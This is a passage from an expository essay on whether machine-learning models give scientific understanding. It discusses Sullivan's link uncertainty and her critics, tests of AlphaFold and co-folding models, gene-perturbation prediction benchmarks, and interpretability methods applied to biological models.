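Gross is less convincing on whether the network will stay accurate beyond its training data. Suzanne Kawamleh has argued that neural networks that replace cloud physics in climate models fail at temperatures outside the range they were trained on. Gross thinks the microRNA network is less likely to fail this way because only a finite number of pairings is possible. But the network takes ten letters of the microRNA and 12 of its target as input, which allows 4²², or about 18 trillion, combinations, and the laboratory measured fewer than two million. The successful test on new microRNAs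 is much better evidence that the network works beyond its training data than the finite number of pairings is.

### Sullivan's argument that opacity is not the main obstacle

In the microRNA study, experiments tied the network's output to something in the cell. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan thinks that when scientists can't understand a phenomenon with a neural network, the usual reason is link uncertainty, a lack of this kind of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She thinks the network's opacity matters much less.

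She introduces the idea with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard with some empty squares. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and this continues until no coin needs to move. The board ends up segregated, although no coin has to move merely because it is in a minority. Schelling wanted to know whether a city could become segregated through people's preferences alone, without institutional racism. His model gave a how-possibly explanation, meaning that it showed how this could happen. About twenty years later, W. A. V. Clark found limited evidence that such preferences do affect where people live. The model could then help explain real segregation, although nobody had learned anything new about how the model worked.

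Sullivan's argument about neural networks runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists can understand a phenomenon with a model without knowing how the model does its calculations.
2. They know enough about neural networks in outline, because they know how they trained and tested them and can find out roughly which inputs matter.
3. Some equally opaque networks give more understanding than others.
4. So something other than opacity makes the difference, and it is how much evidence links each network to its subject.

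Her example for the claim about calculations is a climate model that has to compute factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A program can do this in more than one way, and a climate scientist does not need to know which one it uses.

Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York described in 2016, condenses a patient's electronic records into a summary for predicting disease. They trained it on the records of about 700,000 patients and tested it on 76,214, using records up to 2013 to predict which of 78 conditions doctors would diagnose in 2014. It outperformed competing models on many of them, including schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. Joel Dudley, one of its developers, said, "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work."

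Deep Patient was surprisingly poor at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test does little to identify who is at risk. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Researchers might use it to form hypotheses about why people fall ill, but they would need trials or long-term studies to show that any of these hypotheses is right.

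Sullivan's second network classifies photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless. She thinks it gives more understanding because doctors already have a great deal of evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer. The third network tries to tell gay from straight people in photographs from a dating site, and reached an AUROC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women with five pictures of each person. Its developers took this as support for the theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also relied on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb. Sullivan considers this network's link to the phenomenon it models the weakest of the three.

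The comparison shows that equally opaque models can differ in how much they help. It's harder to tell how much of the understanding in the melanoma case comes from the network, since dermatologists already knew what melanoma looks like. Sullivan raises a similar worry and replies that even if models are only temporary tools, scientists can learn from them without knowing more about their inner workings.

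### Räz and Beisbart's reply

Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, accept that link uncertainty limits understanding, but point out that this does not rule out opacity limiting it too.

They reject the comparison with factorials. A short rule gives the factorial of any number, so a programmer can check that a program computes it correctly, but no such rule identifies the images that show a handwritten 7. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 pixels, and people have labelled only some tens of thousands of them. Schelling's model isn't a good comparison either. Schelling chose its rule himself, and anyone can reason about what the coins will do, whereas a network's rules emerge in training and are too complicated to state.

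They also doubt that scientists have enough broad knowledge of how networks work. Sullivan relies partly on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Such a map describes the network's behaviour only for one image and others very similar to it. Some widely used methods for making these maps have also failed basic tests of whether the maps depend on what the network has learned.

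Räz and Beisbart also don't think Sullivan's examples provide much understanding. Deep Patient predicts well, but good predictions alone don't explain. Sullivan says it also gives a how-possibly explanation by showing how one model could predict many diseases. Räz and Beisbart answer that we learn something about modelling from this, but nothing about disease. Their objection is strong because Schelling's model proposes a cause of segregation, while Deep Patient, at least as Sullivan describes it, proposes no cause of schizophrenia. Räz and Beisbart agree that it can point researchers towards new hypotheses, but they consider this a weak form of understanding. It may help people grasp which conditions go together without explaining why, much as sorting organisms into species helps biologists.

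Räz and Beisbart's main argument is that nobody fully understands why neural networks do well on new cases. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels they had shuffled at random. The networks still learned to give the shuffled label for nearly every training image, which they could do only by memorising them. The same kind of network does well on new images when it is trained on correctly labelled ones, and the usual statistical theories did not explain the difference. Räz and Beisbart argue that without an explanation, scientists cannot rule out that a successful network relies on accidental correlations instead of the features that explain the outcome.

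They hope for better theory, because a network whose error was proven to stay low even in the worst case would probably not be relying on spurious correlations. This is too optimistic about confounding, because such proofs usually assume that new cases come from the same population as the training data. A network could have a guaranteed low error and still rely on yellow fingers to predict lung cancer.

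Sullivan could say that reliance on the wrong features is itself a case of link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart reply that the two problems can't be cleanly separated, because researchers who reduce link uncertainty will usually learn more about the model too. For example, the trials of lowering blood sugar connect the kidney model from earlier to the disease only if the model responds to blood sugar in roughly the right way, and doctors would have to learn something about the model to find out whether it does.

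Scientists could test the model without looking inside it, though. They could enter patients' blood results from before and after a treatment that lowers blood sugar, and compare the change in the model's risk estimates with the change in risk that a trial found. Räz and Beisbart are right that scientists need to know how a model behaves before they can rely on it for an explanation. But testing it from outside may be enough for that, as Sullivan suggests, and knowing its internal numbers may add little.

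### Two ways for the link to fail

Michael Tamir and Elay Shech split link uncertainty into two problems. A model may lack evidence that connects it with its subject, or its data may not represent the subject properly. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, largely welcomes the distinction and gives the example of a network trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The network rated patients with asthma as low risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals already gave these patients treatment that lowered their risk. But doctors deciding whom to treat needed to know the risk without that treatment, which the data did not represent.

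The two problems need different remedies. Another hundred thousand records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed that asthma patients with pneumonia rarely die there. Recognizing the problem required knowing how the hospitals treated these patients.

Tamir and Shech propose that a machine learning model helps people understand relationships between features in the data, and that it is a mistake to expect it to show why a feature is predictive. Sullivan accepts this for some uses but thinks it leaves out what many scientists want, which is to understand cells, patients or the climate. These scientists use relationships in the data as a step towards that understanding, and the explanation comes from the model together with outside evidence. Both sides agree that the model doesn't establish causes on its own.

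### Toy models and phenomenological models

Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* argues that a neural network can represent a cell or a patient even if its internal calculations look nothing like one. The paper compares neural networks to toy models, the very simple and unrealistic models used in many fields. In Schelling's model, for example, moving costs nothing and only one preference matters, unlike in any real city. Neural networks are not simple, but Sullivan argues that they simplify and distort reality in similar ways. They may, for instance, use a reliable stand-in for a cause or shrink every photograph to the same small size.

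She borrows an account of representation from the philosopher James Nguyen. On this account, a model can represent something it doesn't resemble if people have a key for translating facts about the model into true claims about the world. A photograph of Barack Obama with its colours inverted looks less like him than an ordinary one, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn just as much from it. In Schelling's model, segregation is inevitable. The key translates this into the weaker claim that a city whose residents have the preferences the model assumes is susceptible to segregation. For the melanoma network, the key would translate facts about which features drive its classifications into the claim that certain kinds of pigmentation may indicate melanoma.

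Before anyone can use the key, they must find out which features the network relies on, and Sullivan concedes that opacity may become a problem at this point. This brings her closer to Räz and Beisbart. She proposes judging a network by whether its distortions do harm, but leaves the question of when they do to later work.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan's comparison with toy models overstates the role of machine learning models in explanation. She thinks they are better seen as phenomenological models, which describe patterns in observations without giving the mechanism. The equation for wagging fingers that Kaplan and Craver discussed is one example. In her view, a machine learning model already has an empirical basis because it captures real dependencies in data, but people don't know the causal mechanism behind those dependencies. She calls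 this lack of knowledge "mechanism uncertainty".

The link between yellow-stained fingers and lung cancer illustrates the difference. It is well established, but someone who had never heard of smoking would not know what explains it. Jensen's term fits this case better than Sullivan's, although the two overlap because Sullivan wants evidence that the dependencies a model finds also operate in the world. The difference affects what researchers should do next. Schelling's model came with a mechanism that Clark could test, but if a network comes without one, biologists have to propose a mechanism before they can test anything.

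Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare machine learning models with phenomenological ones, but they do so to argue that people who build machine learning models mostly don't need the theories of the field they work in, and that this affects how easily a method transfers between fields. The microRNA network is at least a partial exception, because McGeary and colleagues designed its layers around how RNA letters pair up and chose binding strength as its output based on what they knew about the mechanism.

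Choices like these also let scientists stay in control of an opaque tool. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that machine learning pushes people away from the centre of science, because computers construct a network's internal representations, which people may be unable to translate into their own terms. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, considers this too pessimistic. He sets two conditions for control, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. What the tool does must meet the standards of the field, and at least some scientists must be able to trace how it reached its result.

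Opacity can weaken both. A network that detects cancer from some non-medical mark on a scan violates the standards of medicine, and its developers may not notice. Psychiatrists who choose the inputs themselves, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex, can say why each is there, but they may not be able to do so for features that a network constructs from raw scans. Ratti replies to Humphreys that a scientific project contains much more than the network, and that scientists can keep control over other important parts. He also warns that using machine learning can lead them to make subtle choices of method that change the aims of their research.

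### Disagreements about words and about models

Some of these disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on what the models can do. Sullivan and her critics could agree that Deep Patient predicts many diseases and suggests hypotheses but does not show why anybody falls ill, and still disagree about whether it gives "understanding", because that depends on how strictly they define the word. Räz and Beisbart themselves say that Sullivan's claim is plausible in a weak sense of the word.

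Other writers use "understanding" more broadly. In *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues draw on Daniel Wilkenfeld's account, in which understanding something means being able to generate a lot of information about it from a little stored information. They apply this to AI systems as well as people, so a network could itself understand proteins or cells to some degree. For López-Rubio and Ratti, understanding depends on whether a biologist can follow the model. The two sides could agree about everything the network does and still disagree about whether it involves understanding.

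The trade-off thesis is also partly a matter of definition, since López-Rubio and Ratti don't call something an explanation if nobody can grasp it. But they also claim that better prediction requires models with more parts than people can follow, and researchers could test this by fitting models of different sizes to the same data. The microRNA study already shows that the claim doesn't hold for every way of using machine learning.

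Sullivan also disagrees with Räz and Beisbart about whether scientists can tell that a network relies on the wrong features without a better theory of how networks learn, a question that no definition can settle. Sullivan expects scientists to find this out mainly through outside checks, such as comparisons with other models and new experiments. This is more plausible for the microRNA network, whose predictions biologists can check in a test tube, than for Deep Patient, whose predictions researchers can compare only with diagnoses that depend partly on which tests a doctor ordered.

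## What protein and cell models have learned

Researchers have run outside checks of this kind on two well-known groups of models, one that predicts the shapes of proteins and one that predicts how cells respond when someone alters their genes. They wanted to know whether the models had captured how proteins and cells work or had reached their answers some other way.

### What AlphaFold takes in and puts out

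A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred, that folds into a particular shape. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presents AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts this shape from the protein's amino acid sequence and a multiple sequence alignment, which lines up the sequences of related proteins. AlphaFold2 can also use up to four templates, which are known structures of related proteins.

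The alignment contains indirect evidence about the protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may make the protein work badly until the other changes to suit it, so positions that tend to change together are probably close together. One part of the network, the Evoformer, uses the alignment to fill in a table with information about how far apart each pair of amino acids is. Another part turns the table into three-dimensional coordinates. The network usually runs a few more times with its own result as an extra input. It also produces scores that estimate how accurate the structure is.

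In 2020 DeepMind entered its model AlphaFold2 in CASP14, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had solved but not yet made public. DeepMind (2021) reports an average error of less than one ångström, about the width of an atom, across 95% of the protein chain.

Knowing a protein's final shape is different from knowing how the chain reaches it. An explanation of folding would cover which parts form first, what holds them together, and how a higher temperature or a change to one amino acid would affect the process. In the standard physical account, a protein settles into a shape with low free energy. Calculating that shape from physics would require a way to compute the energy of any possible shape and a way to search an astronomical number of them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that AlphaFold2 does not explicitly derive structures from a compact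 theory of folding, and that nobody has a complete explanation of why it works so well.

A predicted structure can still be part of an explanation. Biologists who want to explain how a drug blocks an enzyme need the enzyme's shape, which can come from X-rays or a neural network as long as it is right. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* cites earlier work in which chemists searched for new drug-like molecules using both AlphaFold2's structures and experimental ones, and found about as many, of similar quality, with each. AlphaFold2's role here is like that of the microRNA network, which supplied binding strengths to a mechanism that biologists already understood.

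### Evidence for a learned energy function

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold2 has learned an approximate energy function. They suggested that the network needs the alignment mainly to find roughly the right shape, which its later stages then refine by lowering the energy. They use "energy" loosely, for a score that is best near the real structure, and do not claim that it equals the thermodynamic free energy.

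To test this, they removed the alignment and gave AlphaFold2 candidate structures as templates, some close to the true structure and some badly wrong. They blanked out each template's amino acid sequence and most of its side chains, leaving little more than the shape of the backbone. If the network could still distinguish good candidates from bad ones, it must have learned something about which shapes suit which sequences.

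AlphaFold2 could tell good candidate structures from bad ones in a test of 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each. A score built from its accuracy estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.925 with the candidates' true quality, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta, a hand-designed energy function. The same score also ranked candidates for the CASP14 proteins better than every ranking method in that contest. Without templates or an alignment, AlphaFold2 predicted the 133 proteins poorly. Its structures had an average similarity of 0.408 to the real ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and more than 0.5 usually means the same overall fold. So AlphaFold2 could recognise good structures that it could not find without those inputs, as Roney and Ovchinnikov's proposal implies.

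This is good evidence that AlphaFold2 has learned more than how to read alignments, but weaker evidence that it has learned physics. A network that had only learned what natural proteins usually look like might also rank candidates well. The two kinds of network should perform differently on unusual proteins.

### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins switch between two distinct folds, often when they bind to another molecule. A network with a good general energy function should predict both. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested 92 such proteins with several versions of AlphaFold2 and its successor, AlphaFold3. The more than 280,000 predicted structures included both folds for only 32 of the proteins, although the training data probably contained both folds for most of the 92. For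 seven proteins outside the training data, about 280,000 more predicted structures produced one success.

They also applied a ranking method like Roney and Ovchinnikov's to pairs of folds. It picked the more stable fold half the time, no better than chance. This is harder than rejecting bad candidates, because both folds are real and may differ little in energy. But a physicist would want an energy function to identify the more stable fold in such pairs.

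AlphaFold2 may predict some structures by recalling ones it has memorised, as the bacterial protein RfaH illustrates. The end of this protein forms a bundle of helices when attached to the rest, but a flat sheet when biologists make it on its own. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold2 the sequence of the end alone, without an alignment of related sequences, and it predicted helices in all 25 attempts. The helical form was probably in the training data, and the alignment for the whole protein pointed to the sheet. They conclude that the network had memorised the helical structure.

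The case for memorisation is strong for RfaH and a few others, but it covers few proteins. The test outside the training data is also small. Biologists have seen the structure of one protein in that test, BCCIPα, only when it is bound to a partner, so it might take the predicted shape on its own. Chakravarty and colleagues report that a newer sampling method found the missing fold of another of the seven. But *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a review from January 2026, still describes deep learning models as tending to predict a single shape.

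### Changing the binding site

AlphaFold3 and similar "co-folding" models predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule bound to it, such as a drug. According to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, AlphaFold3 placed the small molecule within two ångströms of its true position in 80.5% of cases on a standard test, and in 93.2% when given the binding pocket. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) report about 60% for a conventional physics-based program that is also given the pocket.

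Masters and colleagues then tested what the models would predict if the pocket were changed. They started with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies much of a cell's energy. Positively charged amino acids in the pocket help hold ATP, which is negatively charged. The researchers replaced the 11 amino acids in closest contact with ATP in three ways: with glycine, the smallest amino acid; with phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket; and with amino acids as unlike the originals as possible.

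All four models kept ATP in place after the change to glycine. When phenylalanine filled the pocket, two still put ATP entirely inside it, and some predicted structures had overlapping atoms. The results were similar for MEK1, an enzyme whose structure with its inhibitor was not in the training data, except that one model had placed the inhibitor wrongly from the start. The researchers then made the same kinds of change to 285 protein complexes and ran AlphaFold3 on them. More than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were.

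To check their expectations, Masters and colleagues ran physical simulations of the altered molecules. ATP was bound 61% of the time in the original CDK2 and 42% in the glycine version. It was never bound after either of the other two changes. The glycine result is therefore poor evidence against the models, since the simulation also left ATP in the pocket much of the time. The other two results are much stronger evidence against them, although they rest on simulations rather than laboratory measurements of binding.

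The models did respond to some changes. When the researchers replaced ATP's negative phosphates with an increasing number of positively charged groups, AlphaFold3 and another model, Boltz-1, eventually moved part of the molecule out of the pocket. In the simulation, that part left after the first positively charged group was added.

Masters and colleagues think the alignment is largely to blame. Changing 11 amino acids hardly affects which related proteins a database search finds, so the network receives almost the same alignment and templates and predicts almost the same structure. Limited training data may be another cause. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, from May 2026, found that the accuracy of current models correlates strongly with how similar a case is to their training data.

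### Looking for physics inside the networks

Researchers have since intervened on the networks themselves. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied Boltz-1, ESMFold and OpenFold, an open reimplementation of AlphaFold2. They took the average difference between the networks' internal numbers for positively and negatively charged amino acids as a "charge direction". Then they pushed the numbers for one helix towards positive charge and those for a neighbouring helix towards negative, without changing the amino acid sequence.

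In all three networks, this turned some pairs of helices into hairpins, in which two strands lie side by side. Opposite charges help hold natural hairpins together. When the researchers gave both strands of a hairpin the same charge in ESMFold, the strands moved about ten ångströms further apart on average. Random changes of the same size had weaker effects than changes to charge.

So these networks use something like the rule that opposite charges attract. This is compatible with the results for altered pockets, even for Boltz-1, which appears in both studies. A network can contain a rough rule about charge and still give more weight to an alignment that conflicts with it.

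In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026), Mehta weakened and smoothed AlphaFold2's internal numbers step by step and tracked how the predicted structures unfolded. For ubiquitin, a small, well-studied protein, the contacts between amino acids broke in the same order as in folding experiments. Random noise of the same strength produced only broken chains. But the method did not recover the second fold of KaiB, a protein that switches folds. For α-synuclein, a protein with no fixed shape, five versions of AlphaFold2 gave five different sets of structures. The ubiquitin match is interesting, but it covers only one protein, and Mehta had to use a much smaller sequence alignment than usual to see the effect.

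Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), in *Match and Correct*, looked for geometry instead of physics in OpenFold. The distance between two amino acids can never exceed the length of a detour through a third. The researchers estimated distances from the internal numbers at each of OpenFold's 48 layers, for 552 proteins, and measured how badly the estimates broke this rule. The violations fell, rose, then fell again across the layers. Khire and colleagues suggest that the network alternates between using evolutionary information and correcting the geometry. They say the evidence is incomplete, because the violations followed similar trends when they shuffled the errors at random. The rule also holds for any set of points in space, so a network could obey it perfectly without learning anything about proteins.

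These studies suggest that the networks have learned some chemistry and a great deal about which sequences go with which shapes. None of them has produced an energy function that a biologist could write down and apply to a new protein.

### Perturbation experiments

Cell models can be tested more directly, because many experiments record what happens after an intervention. In a perturbation experiment, biologists switch a gene on or off in some cells, usually with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and compare them with unaltered controls to measure the effect. In Perturb-seq, one version of this experiment, they alter different genes in different cells within one large batch, then measure the RNA in each cell to see how active its other genes are.

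About 20,000 genes form about 200 million possible pairs, too many for any laboratory to test. Drug companies would like models to predict the missing results. Many hope to use foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Here, the data are RNA measurements from millions of cells, most of them unperturbed. Some researchers see such models as a step towards virtual cells that, unlike whole-cell simulations, learn from data how a cell behaves.

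*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven models with rules simple enough to work out on paper. Five were foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE), three of which needed an extra step because their developers had not designed them to predict the effects of gene perturbations. The other two, GEARS and CPA, were deep learning models built for that task.

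For pairs of genes, the main rule was the additive baseline:

predicted effect of A and B together = effect of A + effect of B

The additive baseline adds the effects of single genes on a logarithmic scale. If switching on gene A doubles the activity of a third gene, and switching on gene B quadruples it, the baseline predicts that switching on both will raise it eightfold. The baseline uses no data from pairs.

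The data came from an experiment in which biologists switched on 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes in K562 leukaemia cells. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with five random splits. They measured error as the distance between predicted and observed activity across the 1,000 most active genes. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline.

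*PRAXIS-VirtualCell* (Ma and Jiang, 2026) reports that, on data from the same experiment, GEARS had an average squared error of 0.0042 across 30 perturbations, compared with 0.0022 for an additive model. The additive model did better in 25 of the 30. Most of the gap came from pairs of genes, where the error was 0.0057 for GEARS and 0.0024 for the additive model.

Additive predictions fail when genes interact. If the two genes in the example raised the third gene's activity only fourfold, the interaction would be buffering, and if they raised it sixteenfold, it would be synergistic. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones. None of the seven models detected them better than a rule that every perturbation leaves the cell unchanged, even though a complex model should have an advantage over the additive baseline, which can never predict an interaction.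 The deep learning models rarely predicted synergy and were usually wrong when they did.

The researchers also used three further datasets to test predictions for single genes whose perturbations were not in the training data. The baseline predicted the average effect of all the training perturbations, whichever gene was involved. No deep learning model consistently beat this baseline, but a simple linear model did when given information from perturbation experiments on a different cell line. Pretraining on atlases of ordinary cells helped only a little. These results fit the causal hierarchy theorem, according to which observations alone almost never determine the effects of interventions, but four datasets are too few to show that the theorem explains them.

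Other groups found much the same. In *PertEval-scFM*, Wenteler, Occhetta and colleagues (2025) used what foundation models had learned about cells without training them further. They report limited improvement over simple baselines, particularly under distribution shift. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at Pfizer, also found that a simple method beat the best deep learning models. In *Systema*, simple averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT across ten datasets.

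Earlier papers had reported better results partly because they used weaker comparisons. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, for example, used three baselines for single genes: a rule that nothing changes, a method that spreads effects along an inferred gene network, and the CPA model. It did not include the average effect, which is hard to beat because many perturbations change some of the same genes.

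### Replies to the benchmarks

Miller and colleagues argued that the scores in these comparisons were poorly calibrated, so a useful prediction might not score better than a useless one. In an invented example, a perturbation changes 20 of 1,000 genes by one unit each, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 units for every gene. Predicting no change gives an expected total squared error of 60, of which 40 is noise. A model that identifies all 20 changes, but adds an independent error of 0.15 units to each of the 1,000 genes, has an expected total of 62.5, so it scores worse even though a biologist would find it far more useful.

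Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They also scored the models on only the genes that changed most, and with a correlation-based measure, and got the same overall result. But a 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, notes that several later benchmarks found measures on which foundation models do better. The review calls the matter undecided and recommends choosing a measure to suit the intended use.

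*Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) instead changed both the data and the models, of which it compared more than 600. Most of the team works at GenBio AI, a company that develops some of the models tested. On the small K562 dataset, with about 100 single-gene perturbations, they also found no clear benefit from foundation models. On their main dataset, which covered four cell lines with more than 2,000 perturbed genes each, the models differed clearly and consistently.

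The researchers made most of their predictions with a method much like Lorenz's search for past weather that resembled today's. A foundation model gives each gene a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar genes have similar lists. To predict the effect of switching off a new gene, they found the genes with the closest embeddings and averaged the effects of switching those off.

The researchers estimated how much error would remain from experimental noise alone. In K562 cells, the best embedding closed 77% of the gap between the error from predicting the average effect and this limit. A model that combined many embeddings reached the limit in two of the four cell lines. In the other two, it closed 86% and 53% of the gap between the error with random embeddings and the limit. These are large improvements, and they show that a model can do better than predicting the average effect.

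The ten best embeddings all came from prior knowledge, such as networks of known interactions between proteins, databases of gene functions, and written descriptions of genes. Models trained on RNA from single cells, including scGPT, did worse, though some clearly beat a basic statistical summary of the same kind of data. The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest, because Cole and colleagues count network-based models as foundation models, while Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested foundation models trained on cells.

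The effects of drugs were harder to predict. None of the embeddings convincingly beat the simple controls at predicting how much each gene's activity would change. Some did better on the easier question of which genes would become more or less active, but combining embeddings did not help. A drug often affects several proteins at once, and far fewer drugs than genes were available for training.

Later work has not ended the dispute. In October 2026 Miao, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues, mostly at Johnson & Johnson, presented *VCLMU*, a virtual cell model that identified the 20 genes that respond most to a perturbation better than its competitors did on all six datasets they tried. On two of these, including the one with the gene pairs, it did only slightly better than the average effect. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, from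 July 2026, reports that a simple correction does as well as deep models on a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a stimulus already tested on other groups.

At the end of 2026, models can clearly beat simple rules at predicting the effects of switching off new genes if they have data on thousands of perturbations in the same cell line and good information about how genes are related. The evidence is much weaker for pairs of genes and for drugs.

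### From predicting an intervention to explaining it

Predicting the result of a new intervention is stronger evidence of causal knowledge than predicting held-out observations. Models that predict every observation equally well can still predict different results for an intervention, as the three mechanisms for the blood marker did. The co-folding models did well on natural proteins but badly when the binding pockets were altered, an intervention that broke the usual link between a protein's family and what it binds.

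The average-effect rule gives the same answer for every gene, yet it often predicts unseen interventions fairly well. A good score therefore shows little about whether a model has learned what a particular gene does unless the model beats this rule by a clear margin, as Cole and colleagues' best models do.

Even then, the prediction may explain very little. Suppose the additive baseline correctly predicts the effect of switching on two genes. Woodward might count this as a shallow explanation, because it covers what would happen under an intervention. But it does not show why either gene has its effect, or why the two effects add up. A pair may be buffering because both genes act through the same pathway, so the second adds little once the first is on. A biologist would have to find that pathway to explain the result.

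The embedding method has the same limit. It may predict that switching off a gene will slow cell division because switching off its three nearest neighbours does, but that only explains how the method calculated its prediction. The neighbours are close partly because biologists had already recorded which proteins interact. Researchers could use those records to look for a mechanism, but a correct prediction does not show which recorded interactions slowed division in these cells.

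Miao and colleagues try to build mechanisms into the model itself. *VCLMU* divides a cell's state into "latent mechanism units", each linked to a small set of genes, and predicts how a perturbation changes each unit. For 86.6% of 1,101 held-out perturbations, the genes that responded overlapped with at least one unit's set more than expected by chance. Many of the overlaps make biological sense, such as those among genes involved in cell division or the response to viruses.

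But an overlap shows that certain genes respond together, which they might do for many reasons. The model also started with information about known pathways and interactions, so it is not surprising that its units resemble them. To show that a unit corresponds to a mechanism, biologists would need to block the process it supposedly represents in living cells and check that the perturbation no longer affects those genes.

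## Getting biological hypotheses from inside a trained model

In the virtual cell model VCLMU, each unit was linked to a set of genes in advance. Most networks have no such labels, so researchers must work out after training what the network has learned. Three common ways to do this are feature attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders. All three describe the network, so conclusions about cells or patients need further evidence.

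### Feature attribution

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. Many versions use Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its players. Suppose that the invented model of kidney failure used only creatinine and blood sugar, and that its average predicted risk was 10%. For one patient, it gives 40% from her creatinine alone, 20% from her blood sugar alone, and 60% from both. (To leave an input out, researchers usually fill in values from other patients and average the results.)

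Creatinine adds 30 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after blood sugar. Its Shapley value is the average of the two:

φ(creatinine) = ½ (40 − 10) + ½ (60 − 20) = 35

φ(blood sugar) = ½ (20 − 10) + ½ (60 − 40) = 15

The values add up to 50 points, the difference between this patient's risk and the average. With more inputs, the calculation averages over every order in which they could be added. Six blood results have 720 possible orders, but a stretch of DNA has far too many to calculate, so researchers use approximations.

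The scores depend on the comparison group. If the average risk in that group were 60%, the same patient's scores would add up to zero. The scores also can't distinguish a cause from a correlate. In the earlier blood marker example, a carrier's risk is 80% and the average is 50%, so a model with only that input gives the marker 30 points whether it causes the disease, results from it, or only shares a cause with it.

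### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and each layer turns that list into a new one. A probe is a simple model, often a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict a known property from one of these lists. If they know the ages of 1,000 patients, they can train a probe on the internal numbers for 800 of them and test it on the other 200. If the probe predicts the ages of those 200 well, the internal numbers contain information about age.

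The network may not use the information that a probe recovers. Kidney function declines with age, so a probe might recover age from numbers that the network uses only to represent creatinine. A probe also cannot find a property that nobody has thought of, because researchers have to supply the labels.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It deals with the problem that a network can store more patterns than it has internal numbers, so that one number often takes part in several unrelated patterns. The autoencoder is a second network, which rewrites the list of internal numbers x as a sum of fixed patterns:

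x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern, usually called a feature, and each f is its strength for one particular input. Features usually far outnumber the model's internal numbers, but training forces nearly all the strengths to zero for any one input. Researchers try to name a feature by looking at which inputs make it strong. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied the method to the cell models Geneformer and scGPT. A standard statistical technique for finding the main directions in data would have missed 99.8% of the features.

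A feature's name is a guess, because a feature that is strong for elderly patients might track their age or the number of drugs they take. To test whether the network relies on a feature, researchers can change the feature's strength and see whether the output changes. They can also estimate the effect from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Even a feature the network relies on may represent something that predicts a disease without causing it, as yellow fingers predict lung cancer.

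### Fragment lengths and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release pieces of DNA into the blood. In a living cell, most DNA winds around spools of protein, and a spool with its DNA is called a nucleosome. According to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*, about 147 letters of DNA wrap around each spool, and another protein holds about 20 more in place. Enzymes cut the unprotected DNA, so the most common fragment in blood plasma is about 167 letters long.

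*Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* introduced Pleiades, a foundation model for human DNA from the company Prima Mente. Its input includes both the DNA sequence and methylation, small chemical tags on the DNA that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood, using samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had the disease, and the two groups were well matched for age and sex.

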